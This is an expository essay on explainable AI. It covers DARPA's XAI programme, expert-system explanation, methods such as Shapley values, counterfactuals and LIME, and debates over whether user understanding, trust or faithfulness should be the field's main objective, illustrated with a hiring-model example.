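# What explainable AI is for: user understanding, competing aims, and whether the field should fix its objectives

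## What explainable AI is and what it was set up to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops and studies ways to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. Most of its work concerns machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. The survey *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, whose system explained the behaviour of simulated soldiers in an army training game. The field stayed small until the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme of the same name in 2016.

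### Why a trained model can be opaque to its makers

A company might receive two thousand applications for a job and use a trained model to rank them. The system turns each application into numbers that represent years of experience, the longest gap between jobs, the field of the degree and the words in the CV, then computes a score from them. At least three people care about that score: the applicant, the hiring manager who reads the top of the list, and the developer who maintains the model.

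The developer chose a type of model, collected records of past applicants and of how the company judged them, and picked a measure of error. A training procedure, rather than the developer, then produced the scoring formula. It scored the past applicants, compared the scores with the recorded judgements, adjusted each parameter (a number in the formula) to reduce the error, and repeated this many thousands of times. *Explainability won't save AI*, a Brookings commentary by Jessica Newman, describes the same division of labour, in which developers design the model and its learning environment but typically do not set particular parameter values or determine how the model reaches an answer.

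A deep neural network can have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. The developer can inspect every parameter and still learn very little, because no single one stands for "penalise career gaps". The effect of a gap depends on many parameters at once and on the rest of the CV. Researchers call such a model a black box, which is slightly misleading, since the developer can see everything inside it. The applicant faces a further obstacle, because the company may keep the model secret. Publishing the parameters would remove that obstacle, but they would still be just as hard to interpret.

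### Kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose the average applicant scores 50, one applicant scores 38, and this applicant differs from the average only in having a fourteen-month gap between jobs and a degree in an unrelated field. With the gap included and the degree left at typical values, the model's score is 44. With the degree included and the gap left at typical values, it is 47. So the gap lowers the score by six points if it is added first (50 to 44) and by nine if it is added second (47 to 38). The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, which is −7.5 for the gap and −4.5 for the degree. Together they account for the twelve points between this applicant and the average. The number of orders grows rapidly with more features,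 so software usually estimates the average from a sample.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of what would have had to be different for the output to change. If the shortlist starts at 45 points, a gap of ordinary length would have put the applicant on it with 47, while a more typical degree would have left them one point short. Methods of this kind search for the smallest change that would change the output, but somebody has to decide what counts as "smallest". It is not obvious, for example, whether an extra year of experience is a bigger change than a second language.

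A *surrogate model* is a simpler model built to imitate a complex one so that people can follow it. The developer might run thousands of applications through the ranking model, record its scores, and fit a short decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) to them. If the tree matches the model on nine shortlisting decisions out of ten, its explanation of the tenth is wrong. A surrogate can also explain a single decision. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, varies one input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to those variations only.

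These explanations are all *post hoc* when a separate method produces them after training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 works, also covers other post hoc forms, including generated text, visualisations and examples. For the hiring manager, an example might be a past applicant whom the model scored similarly.

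The alternative is an *interpretable model*, one simple or constrained enough that a person can follow its working directly. For hiring, this could be a scorecard that gives two points for each year of experience and five for a relevant degree. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in their head, decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately, and algorithmically transparent if mathematical analysis can show how it will behave. A model that meets one of these standards also meets those listed after it. A scorecard with four thousand lines would not be simulatable, even though each line is trivial. Some researchers argue that only interpretable models should be used for high-stakes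 decisions.

Who is asking for an explanation matters as much as the method used to produce it. In *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly consider a hiring system of this sort, which screens candidates before interview. The applicant wants to verify that the screening is fair, which is a separate matter from what the applicant may legally demand. Attributions help hiring managers and "watchdogs", such as a union or an ethics department, see whether the model relies on protected characteristics, while the model's confidence in its prediction is useful to everyone. A developer would look for something different, such as a sign that the model relies on the layout of the CV.

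### Explanation in expert systems

Researchers worked on explanation long before neural networks became dominant. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned with rules that specialists had supplied. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. When the program prompted for a test result, a doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was evaluating. Typing "how" showed the rules behind a conclusion. The explanation was a readable trace of the program's own steps, so there was little doubt that it matched them.

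A trace of a program's steps can't show why the programmer chose them. For example, a program at MIT that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis reduced the dose when a patient's blood calcium was high. A trace could show this reduction but not the medical reason for it, which the programmer had known but left out of the code. William Swartout's XPLAIN, published in 1983, grew out of this work. It generated the advisory program from an explicit model of the medical facts and kept a record of the derivation, so it could also explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm.

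Kass and Finin reviewed explanation systems of this period in 1988 and concluded that a good explanation depends on the goals and knowledge of the person receiving it. The bibliography *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that they argued for giving systems a model of each user. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha similarly judge that the early work as a whole fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation by itself.

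### DARPA's programme

DARPA issued its call for proposals on 10 August 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency attributed the difficulty of explaining AI systems partly to AI's success. Older systems left a trace people could read, but they were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. The learned models that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA wanted machine learning techniques that, combined with good ways of presenting explanations, would allow end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" emerging AI systems.

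The end user in this sentence is someone who depends on a system's output and has to act on it. DARPA gave two examples: an intelligence analyst who must decide which of the software's recommendations to pursue, and a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system in future missions. The hiring manager is in much the same position, but the job applicant is not an end user because applicants do not use the ranking system. Some outsiders thought of people in the applicant's position straight away. McGill University's *A new research trend* (2016), a note on the call from the following week, opens with bank loans and job applications.

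In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for bidders on 11 August, Gunning (2016) listed six questions that such a user has: why the system did what it did, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

DARPA suggested three strategies. "Deep explanation" meant altering neural networks to learn more explainable features, or training a second network to generate explanations. "Interpretable models" had the same meaning as above. "Model induction" meant experimenting on any model as a black box to infer an approximate, explainable one. This is the surrogate approach, and DARPA cited LIME as an example. The programme covered both interpretable models and post hoc methods. DARPA also assumed an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's chart of that tension puts deep learning at the accurate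 end and decision trees at the explainable end, but it is labelled "notional", so it illustrates the assumption and isn't evidence for it.

The plan for measuring success had five headings:

- user satisfaction, meaning users' ratings of how clear and useful an explanation was
- the user's mental model, meaning their working idea of the system, which evaluators would test by asking, for instance, what it will do next
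- task performance
- trust, with the single entry "Appropriate future use and trust"
- correctability, or whether the user can find and fix errors, which Gunning marked as extra credit

DARPA then answered bidders' questions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016). It described the user as an expert in the subject matter but not in AI, and told bidders that they did not have to tailor explanations to a user's level of expertise. That set aside much of what Kass and Finin had asked for. Explanations had to give an understandable rationale for the machine's decision, but did not have to persuade anyone that they were correct. The program covered research on how explanations create trust, but not the general problem of trust between people and machines.

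Work began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studying the psychology of explanation. In the twelfth team's model, as Gunning and Aha describe it, a user receives a recommendation with an explanation, which informs the user's mental model of the system. That mental model helps or hinders the user's performance, and the whole process leads to appropriate or inappropriate trust. To test this process, the evaluation plan compared people who used a system with explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and included a control group using a standard system that could not produce explanations.

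Turek, the programme's later manager, reports in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies by the end, roughly 10,800 of them unsupervised, for instance through online platforms. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for the help to matter, they were more useful when the system was wrong, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. Users' trust rose much further when they could also give the system advice. Turek's summary gives no effect sizes, so it is better read as the managers' conclusions than as a set of measurements. Turek also expanded the intended audience from the end user of 2016 to include developers, who use explanations to refine a system, and regulators, who need to see that its decisions meet legal requirements.

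### The early lists of aims

While the programme was running, other researchers were collecting a growing list of goals for explanations. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found nine in the literature up to 2019 and remarked that almost no two papers fully agreed on them. The table gives the main audiences they assigned to each goal and the number of works they cited for it. Many works appear under several goals. The questions about hiring are illustrations.

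| Goal | Main audiences | Works cited | A question about the hiring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Everyone | 111 | What does the model take into account? |
| Transferability | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 | Will it work for a different kind of job? |
| Accessibility | Product owners, managers, people affected | 31 | Can non-specialists help to improve it? |
| Confidence | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 | Is it stable enough to depend on? |
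| Fairness | People affected, regulators | 14 | Does it disadvantage a protected group? |
| Trustworthiness | Domain experts, people affected | 9 | Will it act as intended? |
| Interactivity | Domain experts, people affected | 8 | Can the manager adjust it and see the result? |
| Causality | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 | Do career gaps cause poor performance at work? |
| Privacy awareness | People affected, regulators | 1 | What has it stored about past applicants? |

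The counts need some care, because informativeness is so broad that nearly any paper on explanation could be counted under it, and because the list mixes practical ends, such as fairness, with properties of a model, such as stability. Still, only nine works are listed under trustworthiness, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observed that papers naming trust as their purpose were not a large share of recent work. They likewise criticised DARPA's definition for including understanding and trust but leaving out fairness, causality and the other aims. Under their own definition, an explainable system gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience.

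Newman's commentary for Brookings groups the aims by the kind of institution that states them. A survey from an engineering body stressed controlling the system, improving it and discovering new knowledge. An overview of DARPA's programme stressed the system's rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and how it will behave in future. A Royal Society briefing for policymakers added protection against bias, compliance with regulation and the agency of the people concerned. The hiring system could meet every aim in the engineering survey without the applicant learning anything.

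### Two readings of the original aim

Researchers still cite DARPA's programme when they argue about what the field is for, but they disagree about what it set out to do. Some think it was mainly about trust. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a long critique of the field, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) adopt what they call the DARPA framework, in which "user-oriented trust is the primary objective", and judge post hoc methods largely by whether they deliver it. This reading dates from the start of the programme. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), a news report from the month of the call, begins with the worry that people will not trust systems they cannot understand. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes increasing users' trust as a commonly claimed motivation for XAI in general, but adds that XAI also succeeds when it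 leads users to distrust an untrustworthy system.

On the other reading, understanding comes first and appropriate trust follows from it. In the 2025 seminar report, Simone Stumpf describes the original vision this way. An explanation of a decision and its reasoning increases the user's knowledge of the AI, which leads a user without AI expertise to trust it appropriately. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar account, in which the programme's two main goals are more explainable models and human understanding of them, and greater trust is a consequence. DARPA's web page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also lists two aims, but it includes trust in the second, alongside understanding.

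On balance, the wording favours the second reading. "Appropriately" fits poorly with a programme meant simply to raise trust, because a user who comes to distrust a bad system has trusted it appropriately. DARPA told bidders that explanations need not persuade, and it left the general problem of trust out of scope. Gunning's plan has five separate measures for the user's mental model and one for trust. But trust appears in the goal sentence, in the six questions and among the five headings, and none of the founding documents ranks the aims. They also do not present understanding as valuable for its own sake; the analyst and the operator need it to make decisions. Afroogh and colleagues also write of *calibrating* users' trust, which narrows the gap between the two readings considerably.

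The abstract of the official retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), gives the goal as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, dropping "appropriately" from the earlier wording. One missing adverb in an abstract is weak evidence that the aim changed, but a reader who started there could easily adopt the first reading.

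Both readings leave out the third verb, "manage." DARPA wanted users to manage these systems effectively. For the operator, this meant deciding when to use a system. In the most ambitious version, it meant spotting and correcting the system's mistakes. DARPA doubted that most machine learning techniques of 2016 could support such corrections.

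## User understanding as the primary objective

The wording of DARPA's aim suggests that understanding comes before appropriate trust, and researchers have since worked out in some detail how one leads to the other. An explanation gives a person information, the information changes what the person understands, and that understanding helps to bring about something the person wants. Researchers who put understanding first defend all of these steps, and their critics usually dispute one of them.

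### From explanation to outcome

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) traces how explanation affects a single user. Hoffman's institute led the psychological work in DARPA's programme, and the paper gives a fuller version of the model that Gunning and Aha described, in which explanations shape the user's mental model, which in turn affects performance and trust. The fuller version begins earlier, with introductory instruction that gives the user an initial mental model, which experience and explanations then refine. Hoffman and colleagues call the account a hypothesis and, like Kass and Finin thirty years before, they make its first step depend on the recipient's goals and knowledge. For example, "Your career gap lowered your score" may explain a rejection to an applicant, but a developer who already knows about the effect learns nothing from it.

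People want more from AI systems than performance and trust. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, collected 29 desired outcomes from more than 100 publications, among them accountability, fairness, safety and usability. Their model follows the same order as Hoffman's but can end in any of these outcomes. An explanation method provides information, and a person who engages with it comes to understand the system better or differently. That understanding affects how far the desired outcome is achieved, and the result shows whether to keep, adjust or replace the method. Context influences both how the information changes understanding and how understanding affects the outcome. A hurried manager may learn less from the same explanation, and a high-stakes decision may require more understanding than a trivial one.

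Langer and colleagues place understanding between explanations and the 29 outcomes, and they criticise papers that treat it as just another effect of explaining, like satisfaction or acceptance. They acknowledge that most of the publications they collected only claim that explanations serve the outcome in question, and that few tested it. The model is therefore a guide to what researchers should test, and its wide acceptance is not evidence that the links it proposes hold.

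The model's most useful distinction is between an outcome being met and someone being able to know that it is met, which Langer and colleagues call the "substantial" and "epistemic" facets. A hiring system is fair if it has the right properties, for instance if protected characteristics have no improper influence on its rankings, but an applicant can know this only if they are able to check. A system can be fair without anyone outside the company being able to tell, and knowing that a system is unfair does not make it fair.

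Explanations mainly inform people. They can do this for any outcome on the list, but they change the outcome itself only in some cases. Understanding a ranking directly increases a manager's autonomy, because the manager can then decide more independently of it. An explanation may also reveal a breach of ethical standards, but someone still has to repair it. A manager who learns where the model fails can better judge how far to trust it, and will probably trust it less.

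### One rejection, three people

The applicant from the earlier example scored 38 when the shortlist started at 45. Suppose the company now tells them that the fourteen-month gap lowered their score by 7.5 points and the unrelated degree by 4.5, and that a gap of ordinary length would have brought them to 47. The applicant, who had blamed the degree, now understands that the gap was enough to keep them off the list. If they spent those months on parental leave, they also learn of a reason to think the ranking treated them unfairly. But they are still off the list, and only the company can reconsider the decision. They also can't do much with the information next time, since the gap is in the past and a different degree would not have been enough.

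The hiring manager wants to interview the best candidates. Suppose the manager sees the same attributions, along with a note that very few past applicants had gaps of more than a year. The manager can now predict that the model will rank people returning from long breaks low, and can tell that it has little evidence about them, so the manager knows which rankings to doubt. If the manager reads those CVs in full and shortlists the strong ones, the understanding has improved the outcome without any change to the model, because the manager's judgement is part of the hiring process. But it may not help if the manager has only an hour to read two hundred CVs.

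The developer wants a ranking that will work for next year's applicants. Attributions for several thousand applications show that CV layout contributes heavily to the score. The developer understands from this that the model has picked up a template common among the company's past hires, so its accuracy on old applications overstates how well it will do on new ones. The ranking improves only after the developer removes the layout features, retrains the model and tests it again.

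Langer and colleagues suggest working backwards through the chain when an outcome fails. If the manager's shortlist is poor, an evaluator should first check what the manager understands. A manager who can't say how the system treats returners may have received the wrong information, or the right information in an unreadable form. If the manager fully understands this and the shortlist is still poor, a better explanation will not help.

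Better understanding can also harm somebody's interests. Applicants who know exactly how a selection test works can game it, which defeats the company's purpose in using it. Langer and colleagues conclude that the right amount and kind of understanding depend on trade-offs between the interests of the people involved, so "more understanding" would be a poor objective even for people who consider understanding the main goal.

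### What counts as understanding

The point of explaining something is to make it understandable to someone. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanation strategies lack a well-defined goal until researchers say what it means for a person to understand a model or a decision. A team that has not defined understanding can still produce attributions, decision trees and written explanations, but it has no standard for choosing among them. Páez notes that AI researchers often build explanations that suit their own needs rather than those of the intended users.

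Páez's own standard comes from a distinction between knowing why and understanding why. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet knows why it is warming, but may have no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption on the scale of Krakatoa. Answering these questions requires some understanding of how the atmosphere works. Páez infers that understanding a single decision likewise requires some understanding of the model that made it. An applicant who hears that the gap lowered their score by 7.5 points knows why they scored badly, but does not yet understand why if they can't say whether a six-month gap would have been short enough or whether two more years of experience would have made up for it.

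This standard is demanding because, for Páez, changing the inputs and watching the outputs is not enough. That yields only generalisations from a few cases, whereas genuine what-if reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. Páez accepts that a simplified model can supply this knowledge, much as a subway map with distorted distances helps people understand a rail network, though how much distortion is acceptable is a separate dispute.

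In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose that XAI researchers treat understanding as a set of abilities that a person has with respect to a system, which makes it easier to test. They reviewed research in philosophy, cognitive and educational psychology, AI and human factors, and found that all of these fields use abilities to analyse or measure understanding. They then grouped the abilities relevant to XAI into six clusters. The table gives example test questions for the hiring system.

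| Ability | What the person can do | A test question |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Tell what a piece of information refers to | What does the "10" beside this applicant's name mean? |
| Assessing | Judge when an output or process is inadequate | Which of these five rejections relied on something it should not have? |
| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will do | Which of these two new CVs will the model rank higher? |
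| Intervening | Change the input or the system to reach a goal | What is the smallest change to this CV that would put it on the shortlist? |
| Explaining | Give the causes of an output, or describe the parts and how they interact | In your own words, why did this applicant score 38? |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system, and their organisation, so that it meets set requirements | Which features and rules would give a ranking that meets our accuracy and fairness targets? |

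Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters as a pyramid, from recognizing at the bottom to designing at the top, with intervening and explaining on the same level. The order is only a tendency, since a developer who knows nothing about recruitment might be able to explain exactly how the model reached a score without being able to assess whether the score is reasonable. Training a deep neural network does not count as designing, because the developer has not specified how the network works.

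Researchers had already tested most of these abilities in experiments. When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin evaluated LIME, they asked participants to choose between equally accurate models that relied on different strategies (assessing), find out why a model was failing (explaining), and improve it (intervening). Other teams asked people to work out what a decision tree would output, or which values they would have to change to get a different output. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that tests the remaining ability, designing.

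Which ability matters depends on the outcome and the person. A rejected applicant who wants to know whether the decision was fair needs to assess what led to it. An outside auditor needs to assess the system's statistics across all applicants and predict whether it will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness. If the system fails that standard, a developer needs to intervene. An applicant planning another attempt needs to predict the ranking and know what to change. Holding the company to account may also require a manager who can explain the decision and defend the reasons for it. Speith and colleagues therefore don't recommend aiming as high up the pyramid as possible.

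A recruitment consultant who has seen hundreds of a system's results may be able to predict reliably who will rank well while knowing nothing about how the system works. Speith and colleagues count this as one way of understanding the system, but Páez considers it a generalisation with a weak basis. The consultant's predictions are all an applicant needs when choosing where to apply, but they could fail without warning once the company retrains the model. A requirement that users "understand" a system is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether predicting the results is enough or users must also know how the system works.

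Abilities are also imperfect evidence of understanding. Someone might understand a system but lack the words to explain it, or repeat an explanation without grasping it. Speith and colleagues reply that they aim for a useful working concept rather than a definition, and that careful testing can expose parroting and lucky guesses, for instance by asking people to rephrase an explanation or make predictions about a range of hypothetical cases. That is reasonable for a field that has to run experiments. The account is weaker on the link between abilities and outcomes, which matters most for its purpose. Speith and colleagues show that researchers can measure these abilities, and they argue from examples that particular abilities serve particular outcomes, but they leave most of those connections for future research to establish.

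### Perceived and actual understanding

*Perceived understanding* is a person's sense of having understood a system, and *actual understanding* is what they can do with that understanding. People can have the first without the second. A company might tell job applicants that its system "looks for relevant experience and a consistent record of work". Many would find this clear and reasonable, but few could use it to work out that a fourteen-month gap counts against them more than an unrelated degree.

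Researchers measure perceived understanding with questionnaires such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, developed by Hoffman and colleagues. Users rate statements such as "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works". Other statements concern whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and helps the user judge when to trust the tool. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, so the scale is meant to measure only that feeling. To check that it separates good explanations from bad, they asked eight volunteers to rate explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points, and deliberately poor ones, which were sparse and partly wrong, averaged 30. The difference was large but, with only eight raters, only marginally significant.

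To measure actual understanding, an evaluator has to set a task with right and wrong answers. Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen methods. For example, users can predict what the system will do next, find errors that the evaluator has planted in an explanation, draw a diagram of the system, or explain it themselves. An evaluator can score the diagram or the user's explanation against an expert's account. In one example, an expert's explanation of cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, and the score is the percentage of these that appear in the user's version.

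If the company shortlists 240 of 2,000 applicants, a participant in a prediction task can be right in 88 per cent of cases by always predicting rejection, without understanding how the system decides. The test cases should therefore include many close to the cut-off, or pairs of CVs that differ in one respect.

Results from different tasks are not always consistent either. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams were not correspondingly better at predicting. In another, by Berry and Broadbent, people could run a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one task. They also warn against assuming that good performance shows a good mental model, although they call this a primary hypothesis of the field.

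Perceived understanding is likely to exceed actual understanding, for several reasons. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people systematically overrate how well they understand everyday objects, and asking people to spell out their explanation tends to correct the error. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of interpretability, cites Herman's warning that human judges favour simple descriptions, so XAI researchers who rely on their ratings may build persuasive systems rather than transparent ones. Companies may also have an interest in users overestimating their understanding. If a rejected applicant might sue, the company is better off with an explanation that leaves the applicant feeling well informed but unable to assess the decision than with one that reveals a fault.

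A false sense of understanding can also perpetuate itself. People look for explanations when they notice a gap in their knowledge, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce flawed mental models. An applicant who feels satisfied has no reason to ask about the career gap. Speith and colleagues therefore rule out self-reports as a test of understanding. Perceived understanding is still worth measuring separately, because it affects whether people ask further questions and whether they use a system.

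### Reaching the outcome without understanding

Speith and colleagues write that understanding is "usually not a goal in itself for XAI". People want it for the sake of fairness, accountability or oversight. But if understanding is only a means, another means may serve those aims better. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applies a general principle of rationality: given an end that concerns what someone believes or understands, people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. One end may have several suitable means. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues similarly that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: making sure that a model works beyond the data it was built on, and improving the decisions clinicians make with it. Explanation methods then have to be weighed against two alternatives,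 relying on a model's proven reliability or building an interpretable model in the first place.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan took this line of thought furthest in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan argues that terms such as "interpretability" lack precise definitions and distract from the real aims, which researchers should pursue directly. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) goes through the aims that Krishnan considers.

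One aim of explainable AI is justification, or having good grounds to believe an output. According to reliabilism, a respected position in the theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain why the process works. On this view, a manager may accept a thoroughly tested model's rankings without understanding them.

Another aim is to prevent discrimination. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the system shortlists 150 of the men and 90 of the women, anyone with these figures can calculate that the rates are 15 and 9 per cent. An auditor could then run made-up applications through the system, look for bias in the past decisions it learned from, and have the developer correct the training data and recalculate the rates. None of this requires knowing how the model combines its inputs. Krishnan concludes that interpretability is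 "one tool among many" against discrimination.

The last of these aims is to settle disagreements between the model and other sources of evidence. Krishnan argues that it is enough to know which indicators each source uses. Agreement between the manager and the model is stronger evidence that their conclusion is right if they used different indicators. If they used the same ones, it may still suggest that the manager is weighing the evidence sensibly. Tests of the model and its training data can reveal which indicators it uses without anyone following the model's calculations.

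Buijsman accepts much of the argument about discrimination but replies that a model that is right 95 per cent of the time may still be wrong about the applicant in front of the manager. Software can flag that applicant as unusual, but it can't show whether the model handled the unusual career sensibly. If the manager's judgment and the model's output both took account of the gap and the years of experience but still differ, a list of indicators doesn't show which weighed them better. Two people who disagreed in this way would ask each other for reasons. Even when the manager and the model agree, they may share a bias. Buijsman adds aims that fall outside Krishnan's main argument, including letting people contest decisions, holding someone accountable and finding faults in a model. Krishnan also allows that scientists who want causal explanations may need interpretable models, and that the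 public may refuse to accept opaque ones.

Buijsman's review covers three other attempts to show that explanations are unnecessary. Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that this person could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. This fails because people can often recognise good reasons without being able to turn them into rules. For example, someone may be able to spot a bad driver but not to program a car. London compares AI to aspirin and lithium, which doctors prescribed for decades without knowing how they worked. Buijsman answers that drugs do not make decisions, and that doctors could always say why they prescribed them. Durán and Jongsma object that any tool for explaining a black box needs to be explained itself. Buijsman replies that many of these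 tools are not black boxes, and that some, such as counterfactual explanations, correctly describe part of a model's behaviour.

Buijsman says these replies are not a positive argument for requiring explanations. They show that Krishnan's substitutes leave something out, and whether that matters depends on the stakes and on how many mistakes people will tolerate. Buijsman also suspects that it is partly an empirical question whether people catch more mistakes when they know why a system gave its output. If they do not, the point about individual cases is much weaker.

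The dispute also depends on which account of understanding one accepts. The auditor who compares shortlisting rates can assess the system and, after enough tests, predict how it will treat future groups. On the abilities account, the auditor therefore understands the system in the respects that matter for this purpose, without using an explanation method. Krishnan would not accept this description, and regards such abilities as consequences of interpretability rather than as interpretability itself. Speith and colleagues concede in a footnote that their position may be closer to Krishnan's than it appears. On the abilities account, the discrimination example shows only that people can do without explanation methods. On Páez's stricter account, it also shows that they can do without understanding.

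Another reason Speith and colleagues focus on understanding rather than directly on outcomes is that different outcomes often depend on the same ability. Researchers who study how to help people assess outputs therefore contribute to fairness, safety and accountability at once. Researchers also can't investigate whether understanding produces these benefits unless they can describe it separately from them.

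### A gap in the usual argument

Some computer scientists and philosophers doubt the chain for a different reason. They argue that much of the literature assumes its links. In the usual argument, a model lacks something such as explainability, an algorithm supplies an explanation, and the explanation is supposed to produce a benefit such as trust. But suppose an attribution method helps the hiring manager understand a ranking. For the applicant to trust the system as a result, the manager must turn this understanding into a justification and the applicant must find it convincing, and neither step is guaranteed. The applicant might also trust the system for unrelated reasons, such as the company's reputation or the system's record. Explainability is then neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. This criticism fits well with what Langer and colleagues found when they looked for tests of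 the claimed benefits.

These critics also argue that current XAI algorithms address only the narrow question of how to represent a complex model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. People have many other questions. The manager may wonder how the model came to penalise career gaps, which depends on the company's past decisions and the choices made in training. The manager may also want to know what really makes a good employee, which is a question about people rather than the model. Methods such as LIME answer neither question. Even the narrow question is difficult, because a function simple enough to follow may imitate the model poorly, and because many models use quantities that have no name in ordinary language.

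The restriction is useful, but it partly depends on how one reads a question such as "Why was I rejected?" Critics who read it as asking how the model came to be as it is will find that attribution methods do not answer it. Most applicants would probably be asking which parts of their application counted against them, and an attribution addresses that. The critics do not deny that XAI algorithms help people understand what a model is doing, but they object to the much larger claims that others make about this help. A simple description of the model's behaviour could plausibly help someone predict its outputs and assess some of them, but it would do much less for a developer who wants to redesign the model.

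### Three meanings of "primary"

Much of the disagreement over whether understanding is XAI's primary objective comes from the word "primary", which can mean at least three things.

Calling user understanding the primary objective can mean that it is worth having for its own sake, but hardly anyone in this debate defends that view. The closest cases are users who are simply curious about a system and scientists who study models to learn something new, and neither has much to do with the applicant, the manager or the developer.

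Calling user understanding the primary objective can mean that it is a necessary step toward other outcomes. Langer and colleagues call it crucial for satisfying desired outcomes in general, which is too strong if it means that no outcome can be met without it. A developer can raise a model's accuracy, or even out its shortlisting rates, by measuring results and adjusting the training. The claim is more plausible if limited to benefits that come from explanations, though it probably has exceptions there too. An explanation that reassures users without informing them might still lead them to accept a system, and acceptance is one of the 29 outcomes. For some outcomes, understanding is part of what people want. A manager can't oversee a system without understanding something about it, and neither can an applicant give informed consent to it. Understanding is also part of the aim whenever someone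 is meant to know that an outcome is met, though they may get it from statistics rather than an explanation.

Finally, understanding can be primary in the sense that it is what XAI itself can be held responsible for. Langer and colleagues write that the explanation process "can only serve to maximize understanding". If people understand a system well enough and it is still unfair, no explanation method can fix the unfairness. Buchholz likewise treats explaining as an aim concerning what the recipient believes or understands. The team that builds an explanation tool for the hiring system can test whether applicants can now assess their rejections, but it can't make the company reconsider them.

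This last meaning is the easiest to defend, provided that the team does not choose the kind of understanding for its own convenience. A tool could teach applicants to predict their rankings perfectly and still be useless to those who need to judge whether the rankings are fair. The team has to choose which ability the tool should support based on the desired outcome, and can then be held responsible for whether people acquire that ability.

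## Whether an explanation must match the model's workings

An explanation can help people predict a model's outputs while being wrong about how the model produces them. Suppose the hiring model penalises long career gaps, but the company's tool tells applicants that it penalises time spent abroad. If most people with long gaps spent them abroad, applicants who believe the tool will often predict their rankings correctly. But they will be wrong about why the model rejected them, and someone who took fourteen months of parental leave at home will also predict the wrong ranking. The tool's explanation is not *faithful*, meaning it does not accurately reflect what the model computes.

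Philosophers disagree about whether someone can understand something through a false account of it. Páez discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of a homeowner who blames vandals for a fire that faulty wiring caused. The homeowner doesn't understand why the house burned down, so understanding seems to require truth. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to deny that the engineer understands the collapse. Páez treats faithfulness to the model as something like a precondition that comes in degrees. On this view, an explanation of a black box has to be as faithful as possible, but designers must balance this against whether people can follow it.

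Other researchers are willing to give up much more fidelity to the model to make explanations intelligible. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) object that XAI often puts fidelity first. They asked ten people how they spot fake online reviews and collected cues such as personal detail and a coherent story. They then prompted a large language model to explain a fake-review classifier's verdicts using those cues. In a comparison with 166 participants, these explanations did better than highlighting the words that contributed most to the verdict on measures including understandability, satisfaction and perceived trust.

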